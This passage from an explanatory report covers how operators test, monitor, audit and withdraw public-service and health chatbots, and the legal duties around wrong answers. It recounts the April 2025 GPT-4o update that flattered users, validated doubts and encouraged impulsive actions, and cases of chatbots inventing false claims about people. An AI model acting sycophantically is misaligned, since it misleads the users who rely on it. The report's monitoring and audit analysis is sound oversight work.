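### Handing over to staff

Some questions will still need a person. Users in the British pilots asked for an adviser who could see their personal information. The chatbot doesn't offer this, though the team eventually wants to connect people with the right department in the same conversation. CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* reports that Singapore's chatbot handles common questions in all four official languages, while officers remain available for complicated or personal ones. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat has no translation feature because the government can't yet guarantee accurate translations. A handover to a person would matter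 even more for people who read little English.

A handover to an adviser should not depend entirely on the model detecting that it can't handle a case. The Heating Grant assistant could show a "Talk to an adviser" button at all times, and program code could offer a handover automatically after two refusals in a row, which would have spared the Which? writer her further attempts. The adviser should receive the conversation and the facts collected so far, so that the woman doesn't have to start again. The adviser should still confirm those facts with her, because the system may have recorded them wrongly.

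The operator has to pay for staff to handle the questions the chatbot doesn't answer. At GOV.UK Chat's answer rate, a service that receives a million in-scope questions a month would leave 120,000 unanswered. If each led to a ten-minute call, the calls would take 20,000 hours a month, the work of about 125 full-time advisers. An operator that plans to fund the chatbot by closing its helpline should do this calculation first.

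## Auditing the service after release

Evidence gathered before release covers one version of the service, the rules in force at the time and the questions people were then asking. When any of these changes, the assistant keeps answering in the same confident tone. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reporting on an audit described below, said that in the summer of 2026 Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly rate of British asylum support as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

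*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody can predict when evidence about a language model's performance will go out of date. A conventional medical prediction program learns one task from one group of patients, so hospitals know that it will get worse as their patients change. General language models did not learn from any such group. Their performance still varies with the instructions, the age of their knowledge and the setting, but not in a predictable direction, so operators have to keep measuring it.

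### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update before releasing it. The update did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

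Several changes in the update had looked beneficial individually, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the trial's measure of success could improve as sycophancy got worse.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring limited the damage, but some users had the faulty version for several days.

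A benefits operator can test each new version for sycophancy with remarks like the neighbour's, described earlier. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and an operator can give its benefits advisers the same power. The operator should also find out before launch whether its supplier will keep the previous version available, because otherwise it may have no version to return to.

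### A monitoring routine

A fixed set of test questions shows whether a new version does worse than the old one. For the Heating Grant, it should include every eligibility rule, each important group of users and every serious error found so far. Existing benchmarks, such as CitizenQuery-UK from Majithia and colleagues, can widen the coverage. The operator should run the whole set after every change, because repairing one fault can introduce another. When Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, put questions to chatbots before and after publishing its articles, Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

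The operator should also run the test set daily, even when it has changed nothing itself, in case the supplier has altered the model without notice. Each run should repeat critical questions several times. If the assistant normally gets a question right nine times in ten, one wrong answer doesn't indicate a new problem, but five wrong answers in ten would.

Advisers grade a random sample of real conversations, after a program has removed names and other personal details, because the fixed test set can't show what users have started to ask. They should read whole conversations, including those in which the assistant declined to answer or the user gave up. They should also track the share of questions that fit none of the tested topics. If that share rises from 2% to 10%, the original test no longer represents how people use the service, even if the answers still look good.

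Complaints can reveal faults too rare to appear in a sample, so every reply needs a "Report a problem" button that sends the conversation to a named team. But someone who receives a wrong "No" has no reason to complain, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Helpline advisers and staff who handle appeals are more likely to discover these cases, and they also need a way to report them.

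### How many answers to grade each week

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers were wrong at release, and the operator wants to notice if the rate rises to 3%. In a weekly sample of 200, advisers should find about four wrong answers at the old rate and six at the new one. But they would find six or more in about one week in five even if the rate had not changed.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator needs about

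n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / 0.01² ≈ 1,400 answers.

In a sample of that size, 28 wrong answers would be normal and 37 or more would count as an alarm. If the service gives a million answers a month, the choice of weekly sample has these consequences:

| Answers graded a week | Grading time a week, at five minutes each | Weeks to collect 1,400 | Extra wrong answers by then |
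|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 hours | 7 | 16,000 |
| 350 | 29 hours | 4 | 9,200 |
| 700 | 58 hours | 2 | 4,600 |
| 1,400 | 117 hours | 1 | 2,300 |

Under the assumptions of the earlier harm calculation, 16,000 extra wrong answers would lead to about 100 extra harmful outcomes. A larger sample is most valuable just after an update, when a sudden change is most likely. The operator could therefore grade 1,400 answers in the first week and 200 a week after that, since the smaller sample is still enough to reveal a large jump in errors.

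Testing 1,400 answers every week would produce about three false alarms a year. Testing 2,200, with the alarm set at 60 wrong answers, would reduce this to less than one a year. The calculation treats the original 2% as exact. That is reasonable if it comes from the 30,000 answers graded before release, but if only 1,000 were graded, the margin of error would be almost a full percentage point, nearly as large as the rise.

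#### Using an LLM judge to watch for changes

A language model can screen every answer, but a change in the share it flags does not necessarily mean that accuracy has changed. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of wrong answers and passes 97% of correct ones. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the share it flags rises from 4.5% to 5.3%. With 230,000 answers a week, that increase would be obvious immediately. But the share would rise just as much if accuracy stayed the same and a new writing style made the judge pass only 96.2% of correct answers.

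People can check a random sample of the flagged answers to find out whether errors have risen or only the style of the answers has changed. About 45% of the flagged answers would be wrong if errors had risen, compared with 30% if only the style had changed. A sample of about 60 is enough to tell the difference most of the time. This is a version of the two-tier monitoring that Kellogg and colleagues recommend, in which people review the cases flagged by frequent automatic screening. Advisers still have to grade some unflagged answers, because the judge may have become worse at catching errors.

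### Monitoring capabilities across services

Another way to find faults early, proposed by Kellogg and colleagues, is to group monitoring results by the capability that tasks share, such as summarising, translating or answering questions. Hospitals now use the same general model for many tasks but usually monitor each task separately.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft consultation notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in all three, but too rarely to cause concern in any one task. After combining the reports, the hospital sees that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

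A benefits agency might run three assistants on one model, for heating grants, housing support and pensions, and grade 467 answers from each every week. If an update raises the error rate of all three from 2% to 3%, detecting the rise takes about 1,400 answers, which the agency collects in one week if it combines the results and in three weeks if it looks at one assistant alone. If only the heating grant assistant gets worse, the combined error rate rises to just 2.33%, and detecting that takes about 11,500 answers, or eight weeks, while the assistant's own results would reveal the fault in three. The agency should therefore check both the combined and the separate results.

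The proposal would also help the agency decide where else to look. If the Heating Grant assistant starts to overlook exceptions on long pages, staff can test the other two assistants before anyone complains. Kellogg and colleagues also want institutions that use the same models to share what they find. This would require a standard way of recording each use, but institutions would not have to exchange patients' data.

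This proposal has not yet been tried. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out a full list of capabilities, how often to measure them, or what thresholds should indicate a problem. They expect very high-risk uses to also need task-specific monitoring and human oversight. An operator with only one assistant could start by grouping that assistant's errors by type, such as missed exceptions or arithmetic mistakes, instead of by topic.

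### Written triggers for restriction and withdrawal

An operator that decides what to do only after a fault appears will be tempted to wait for more evidence. It should agree on the responses before launch and give the risk owner named in the safety case the power to carry them out. For the Heating Grant they could be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version fails a critical question in the fixed set | Keep the old version in use |
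| The supplier changes the model without notice | Advisers approve every answer until the new version passes |
| 37 or more wrong answers in a sample of 1,400 | Grade a second sample within two days, and restore the previous version if it confirms the rise |
| One confirmed serious error from any source | Advisers approve every answer on that topic from the same day |
| Two serious errors in one weekly sample of 1,400 | Switch the assistant off and send users to the helpline |
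| An answer that puts someone's life in danger | Switch the assistant off immediately |

The two triggers for serious errors differ because one such error in a sample is weak evidence of the overall rate. If the service were exactly at its limit of 1 in 10,000, a weekly sample of 1,400 answers would contain at least one serious error about one week in eight, and two or more less than one week in a hundred. Waiting for a reliable estimate would take too long, since detecting a doubling of the rate to 2 in 10,000 requires about 80,000 answers.

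After any serious error, staff should search the logs for other users who received the same advice and contact them where possible, because repairing the assistant does not help an eligible woman who has already given up on her claim. The law may also require a report to a regulator.

The advisers who take over after a withdrawal also need to stay in practice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on a model can lose their skills, which makes it hard to switch the model off when it deteriorates. They suggest that staff regularly do important tasks without it. The operator should also rehearse the withdrawal, because even OpenAI needed a day to restore a model that it owned.

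### Three outside audits

An operator that evaluates its own service has an interest in the result. Outsiders can publish findings the operator would rather keep quiet, though they can't read the logs. Three audits of consumer assistants show how much outsiders' methods differ.

#### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Full Fact's staff scored the replies by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

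Full Fact calls the overall results "mixed". Many answers were reliable, and none of the assistants repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole UK, which could mislead someone about a benefit. TRT Haber reports that several assistants gave different answers on different days when asked when England had last won a major football tournament, sometimes the correct year, 2025, and sometimes 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

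Another mistake shows why a plausible number needs checking. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

The audit's main strength is that it repeated its questions daily, because a single round would have missed many of these inconsistencies. Its main limitation is that it used only 22 questions, although asking them of five assistants over 70 days produced 7,700 replies.

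#### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much wider study. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the results.

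In the main report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common kind was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini accounted for much of the 45%, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

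The problems are unlikely to be peculiar to one market, because the research covered a range of countries and languages. But the assessors worked for publishers whose reporting the assistants use, and publishers have reason to be strict about sourcing. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a 2026 round.

#### The health audit in BMJ Open

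In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. The results were published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic, with 30% rated "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly" problematic.

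The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes this as a stress test. It is a good way to find weaknesses, but the result does not mean half of all health answers are problematic.

The versions tested were also old by the time the results appeared. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The audit is therefore poor evidence about the assistants people use now, though its questions would still be worth asking them.

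### Why the headline rates cannot be compared

The figures of 45% for news and 49.6% for health each depend on how serious a fault has to be before it counts, so they don't show that chatbots are about equally bad at both. ASIS International reports that in the broadcasters' study, 20% of answers had major accuracy errors, 45% had a significant issue of any kind, and 81% had at least one problem. The health audit's figure would be 19.6% if it counted only highly problematic answers.

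Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, also produced two very different figures from the same answers. In its 2026 study, nearly 36% of replies about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company's own AI model graded the replies, so the figures also depend on how well it grades.

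Audit results also depend on the form of the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports an audit from February 2026 in which six chatbots answered 150 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC news. The best three were right 94% to 96% of the time. Newer models may explain some of the contrast with the broadcasters' 45%, but a chatbot choosing among given answers cannot misattribute a quotation or leave out context. The 45% is also an average across assistants, while the 94% to 96% covers only the best three.

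Auditors may not be testing the version that the public uses. In an earlier trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached its model through the developer API rather than ChatGPT. Google made a similar objection and added that the Gemini models tested were out of date. It also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact replied that outsiders can't tell which version people are using. Companies could settle this by showing the version beside each answer.

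Comparisons over time are more informative if the auditor keeps the method the same. Between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and the larger one that summer, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found the opposite trend when it audited how often chatbots repeat false claims. NewsGuard (2025) reported an average of 35% in its anniversary audit, up from 18% a year earlier, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January 2026 figure at more than 28%. NewsGuard tests claims circulating at the time, so a rise may reflect false claims that are harder to recognise as well as worse chatbots.

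Full Fact has published its questions and benchmark answers, so an operator whose service covers the same subjects can use them to test its own service and the consumer assistants by the same criteria. The operator should add similar unpublished questions, because newer models may have learned the published answers.

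## Legal duties and proposed standards

No general law requires the operator of the Heating Grant assistant to grade 30,000 answers or publish an error rate. Its legal duties depend on what the software is for, whether a statement concerns a particular person, whether an organisation bases a decision on that statement, and whether somebody suffers a loss. To see how the European rules would apply, suppose a benefits agency in an EU country pays the grant.

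### Duties to be accurate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets an explicit accuracy rule only for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum figure. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the accuracy levels and how it measured them. For most high-risk uses, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

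A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and systems that triage emergency patients. A program that decides the woman's claim would clearly be high-risk, and an assistant that only recites the rules probably would not. An assistant that tells her "Yes, you qualify" is harder to classify, because it evaluates her eligibility in the ordinary sense, although the agency will decide later. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that only prepare for an assessment. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Until they are final, an operator that wants to avoid these duties has a reason to keep its replies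 general, even where a personal answer would be more useful.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which National Law Review describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act. It postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, the latter date according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. A benefits agency therefore does not have to comply with Article 15 until 2 December 2027, even if its system is high-risk.

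The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the UK has kept a very similar version. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. The duty covers only information about identifiable people. If a model tells a woman "Your savings must be below £10,000" and that limit is outdated, the duty does not help her, because the model has misstated a rule, not a fact about a person.

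It matters when a model invents facts about someone. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was told, falsely, that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb complained on his behalf in 2025. In 2024, noyb had complained about a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date but not correct it.

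These complaints raise a question that was not foreseen when the GDPR was drafted. A company can correct a false entry in a database, but a model may produce a false sentence that nobody stored. OpenAI can argue that users know the output is a prediction and may be wrong. noyb argues that a warning does not remove the duty to be accurate. The UK's data protection regulator takes a middle position, in which the accuracy required depends on the model's purpose. On that view, a story-writing tool may invent things, but a company that promotes its assistant as a source of facts has a much weaker excuse.

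### Duties to explain

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it gives the public no rights. Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and the organisation that made it used a listed high-risk system. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, which has been postponed, so it is unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027.

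The GDPR already gives a similar right. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade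 secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

Suppose a program automatically refuses the Heating Grant to a claimant who has £12,500 in savings. A printout of the model's weights would fail the Court's test. The explanation "You would have qualified with savings below £12,000" could pass if it is true. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that a model makes up afterwards. If ordinary program code applied the savings rule, the agency can prove its explanation by producing the code. If a language model made the decision, the agency would need the test described earlier, in which staff change one fact at a time.

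### Why most chatbot answers fall outside these duties

The law protects people whom an organisation turns down better than people whom a chatbot discourages from applying. If a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible woman that she does not qualify and she gives up, she has no decision to challenge because the agency never considered her case. If she had applied anyway and received an automated refusal, she could have demanded an explanation.

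In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the assistant's verdict could become an automated decision if the agency saved it and staff relied on it when processing her claim.

General assistants can also avoid the AI Act's accuracy rules, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. ChatGPT, for example, does not count as a benefits system just because someone asks it about benefits. Providers of general models have separate duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, assessing serious risks, but these do not require answers to be correct. Nor does Article 50, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

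### Health software in the United States and Britain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

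For the last condition, the FDA recommends plain-language information about the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The professional should also learn which facts about the patient mattered and which were missing. The guidance describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program doesn't meet the condition because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the suggestion. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet it either, because the doctor has no time for review, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

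Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers cannot use this exception, however clear its explanations are. The FDA gives the example of a program that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose. US law thus lets an explanation replace the regulator's review only if the reader is qualified to judge the explanation. This fits the evidence that explanations often make wrong answers more convincing to lay readers.

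In practice the FDA leaves most health chatbots alone. Other FDA policies exempt low-risk functions for patients from enforcement. MeriTalk reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency would not try to shut down something "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" over one inaccurate result. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI, which writes text or creates images.

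*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the FDA should act. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments, not as a diagnostic tool, which the Center considers misleading. The FDA's own wording supports the Center if a chatbot tells a particular user how urgently to seek care or which treatment to choose. OpenAI's position is stronger if the chatbot explains in general terms what a blood test measures. One product does both, and can switch between them within a conversation. The FDA has begun to consider this problem and asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes patient-facing output any less directive, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

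British law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the American exception for software that a clinician can review. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. A company can therefore stay outside the medical device rules by choosing its claims carefully, even if millions of people ask its assistant about symptoms. Software that the National Health Service uses in care must meet a separate safety standard, DCB0129, which requires the manufacturer to write a clinical safety case. This is the closest existing legal counterpart to the safety case for the Heating Grant, but the standard does not cover consumer assistants used at home.

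### Who pays for a wrong answer

Even when no regulator checks an answer beforehand, a user may be able to claim compensation afterwards. The best-known ruling on such a claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

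The airline argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct rule was on the linked page, and that its contract terms excluded the claim. It also denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

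He then applied the ordinary Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Each part would raise a different difficulty for the woman with £11,000.

| The claimant must show | Moffatt | A wrong "No" about the Heating Grant |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | Moffatt was a customer of the airline | Less certain, because the agency sells her nothing |
| An untrue or misleading statement | The reply contradicted the airline's own page | Clear; a "Yes" without the deadline could also be misleading |
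| A lack of reasonable care | The airline did not explain why customers should trust the page over the chatbot | Depends on the agency's testing and its response to earlier errors |
| Reasonable reliance | Customers need not check one part of a website against another | The agency would point to its warnings and links |
| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare | She must show that she would otherwise have claimed in time |

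Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, and the tribunal calculated that the reduced fares would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. It awarded the difference of $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The tribunal decided the case on written evidence, and its decisions don't bind courts. Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company that does might win. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the case may not have involved a language model. Most importantly for an operator, the tribunal did not say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but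 expected many similar cases. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault regards it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. That seems right, since the tribunal dismissed the only novel argument in the case.

#### The new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect.

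The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so someone who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice might receive compensation. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as a grant that an eligible woman misses.

Even that claim faces an obstacle, because the Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held under the old law that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that its answers are information too. The claimant could reply that the software is the product and that, unlike paper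 and ink, its function is to produce safe advice. The second argument seems better, but the Directive is too new for any court to have decided the question.

#### False statements about people

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the story was untrue, so the court found that he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. It also found no negligence by OpenAI and no damage to Walters.

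Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over a statement in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says that customers cancelled contracts as a result, which is the kind of loss Walters could not show. In Germany, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI in September 2025 over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding. The court treated the statement as xAI's own.

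Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia, while the Canadian tribunal saw no reason for a customer to double-check. The cases don't conflict directly, because they differ in who was misled and what he knew. They still give operators a legal reason to add warnings, even though general warnings do little to help readers reject wrong answers.

### Proposals for new duties

#### A duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output produced without appropriate care for truth (University of Oxford, *Large language models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, 2024). They found that duties to tell the truth in European law mostly bind particular sectors, professions and state institutions, and rarely private companies, a gap they want to close. A benefits agency may therefore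 have a stronger duty to tell the truth than OpenAI, even if far more people put their questions to ChatGPT.

Under their proposal, providers would have to put truthfulness ahead of persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. They would also have to disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output. Providers would therefore have to show how they build their models as well as how often the models are wrong. However, a model that puts truth before helpfulness will probably decline more questions, and some of the people asking them will have nowhere else to ask.

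A harder problem is who decides what is true. Wachter and colleagues warn that companies' guardrails already let a few firms decide which sources are reliable, and propose open, democratic processes instead. A court could easily settle what the savings limit is, because the rule is in a statute, but it would struggle with a disputed treatment or a historical controversy. A duty limited to published official rules and settled medical guidance would be enforceable, though it would not cover much of the slow damage to science and shared knowledge that prompted the proposal.

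#### The objection that accuracy is the wrong target

Li and colleagues argue that regulators focus too much on accuracy. Their "accuracy paradox" is that people check less as a system becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. They also point to answers that are "not inaccurate" but still steer people by presenting one view as a consensus or by including advertising in helpful advice.

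The first part of this argument depends on how often users act on serious errors. In the earlier harm calculation, they acted on 30% of them. If an operator halved errors of every kind, harmful outcomes would rise only if users acted on more than 60% of the remaining serious errors. Overreliance on that scale is possible, but an operator can measure it rather than assume it. Even where greater accuracy improves safety, harm may fall by less than the error rate does.

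The second part is more persuasive. An accuracy rule would not have caught the chatbot in the Chinese hospital trial steering patients towards tests and away from medicines, or a reply that leaves out the claim deadline. But measures such as autonomy and diversity of viewpoint are much harder to test than accuracy, and it is easy to claim to have met a vague duty. For a public service, it would be better to measure accuracy and the share of users who make the right decision.

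#### Compulsory user testing

Bean and colleagues found that people using a chatbot did far worse than the model alone, and recommended tests with real users before public release. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes an FDA discussion paper of 18 August that considers related tests for medical devices that use generative AI. The discussion paper ranks a device on two scales, how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. Before release, a device would go through benchmark tests and then "clinical confirmation", which could involve testing on past patient data, running silently alongside normal care, standardised patient interactions, review by clinicians or a prospective study.

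Several of these options would not show what users do with an answer. Past data and silent running leave out the patient's reaction, and a standardised patient follows a script. A rule that accepted any of them could allow a device with the weakness that Bean and colleagues found. For products that patients use alone, at least one required test should measure what real people decide after using the product.

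Testing need not be expensive for a large company. The trial of 2,080 people described earlier would cost about £4,700 in participants' fees at the £2.25 each that Bean and colleagues paid, though recruiting carers and people with limited literacy would cost more, and the experts' time would add to the total. Delay is a more serious problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales in principle but warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but its point is sound when a supplier changes its model every few weeks. A regulator could require a full trial at launch and after major changes, and accept tests using scripted conversations in between.

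Any compulsory test also needs a pass mark. Lenz objects that the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not discuss how makers should derive the requirements behind a pass mark, and considers this the question to answer first. The proposals are at an early stage, and the paper emphasises that it is not even draft guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

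#### Independent evaluation before release

The FDA's paper compares the assessment of devices with the training and licensing of doctors. Outside examiners test doctors before they are licensed, so the comparison supports outside evaluation of devices. Requiring independent evaluation would go further than the AI Act, which lets most providers of listed high-risk systems do their own assessments.

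At an assumed £40 an hour, the 2,500 hours of grading calculated earlier would cost £100,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but prohibitive for a small charity that wants to offer debt advice. Requiring this grading of every provider could mean that only the largest companies offer such services. Public funding, or an exemption for low-risk topics, would reduce that effect.

The benefit is also temporary, because an approved version may be out of use within months. The evaluator therefore needs the right to test again. It also needs to keep its questions private, since the FDA envisages tests that can be reused. Operators that rent a model may be unable to supply details of how it works, so the FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential "master files", MedTech Dive reports.

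The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if products are monitored more closely afterwards. That would bring useful products to patients sooner, but the first users would bear more of the risk. This approach is defensible only if the regulator can withdraw a product quickly. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar arrangement before but has been reluctant to agree to it in practice.

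#### Standards for studies and for management

The CHART statement, published in 2025, is a 12-item reporting checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its items include the model and version, the date and wording of the questions, and how the researchers judged the answers. Reporting such details would have shortened the dispute over whether Full Fact had tested the version that the public uses. TRIPOD-LLM, also from 2025, covers medical studies of language models more generally.

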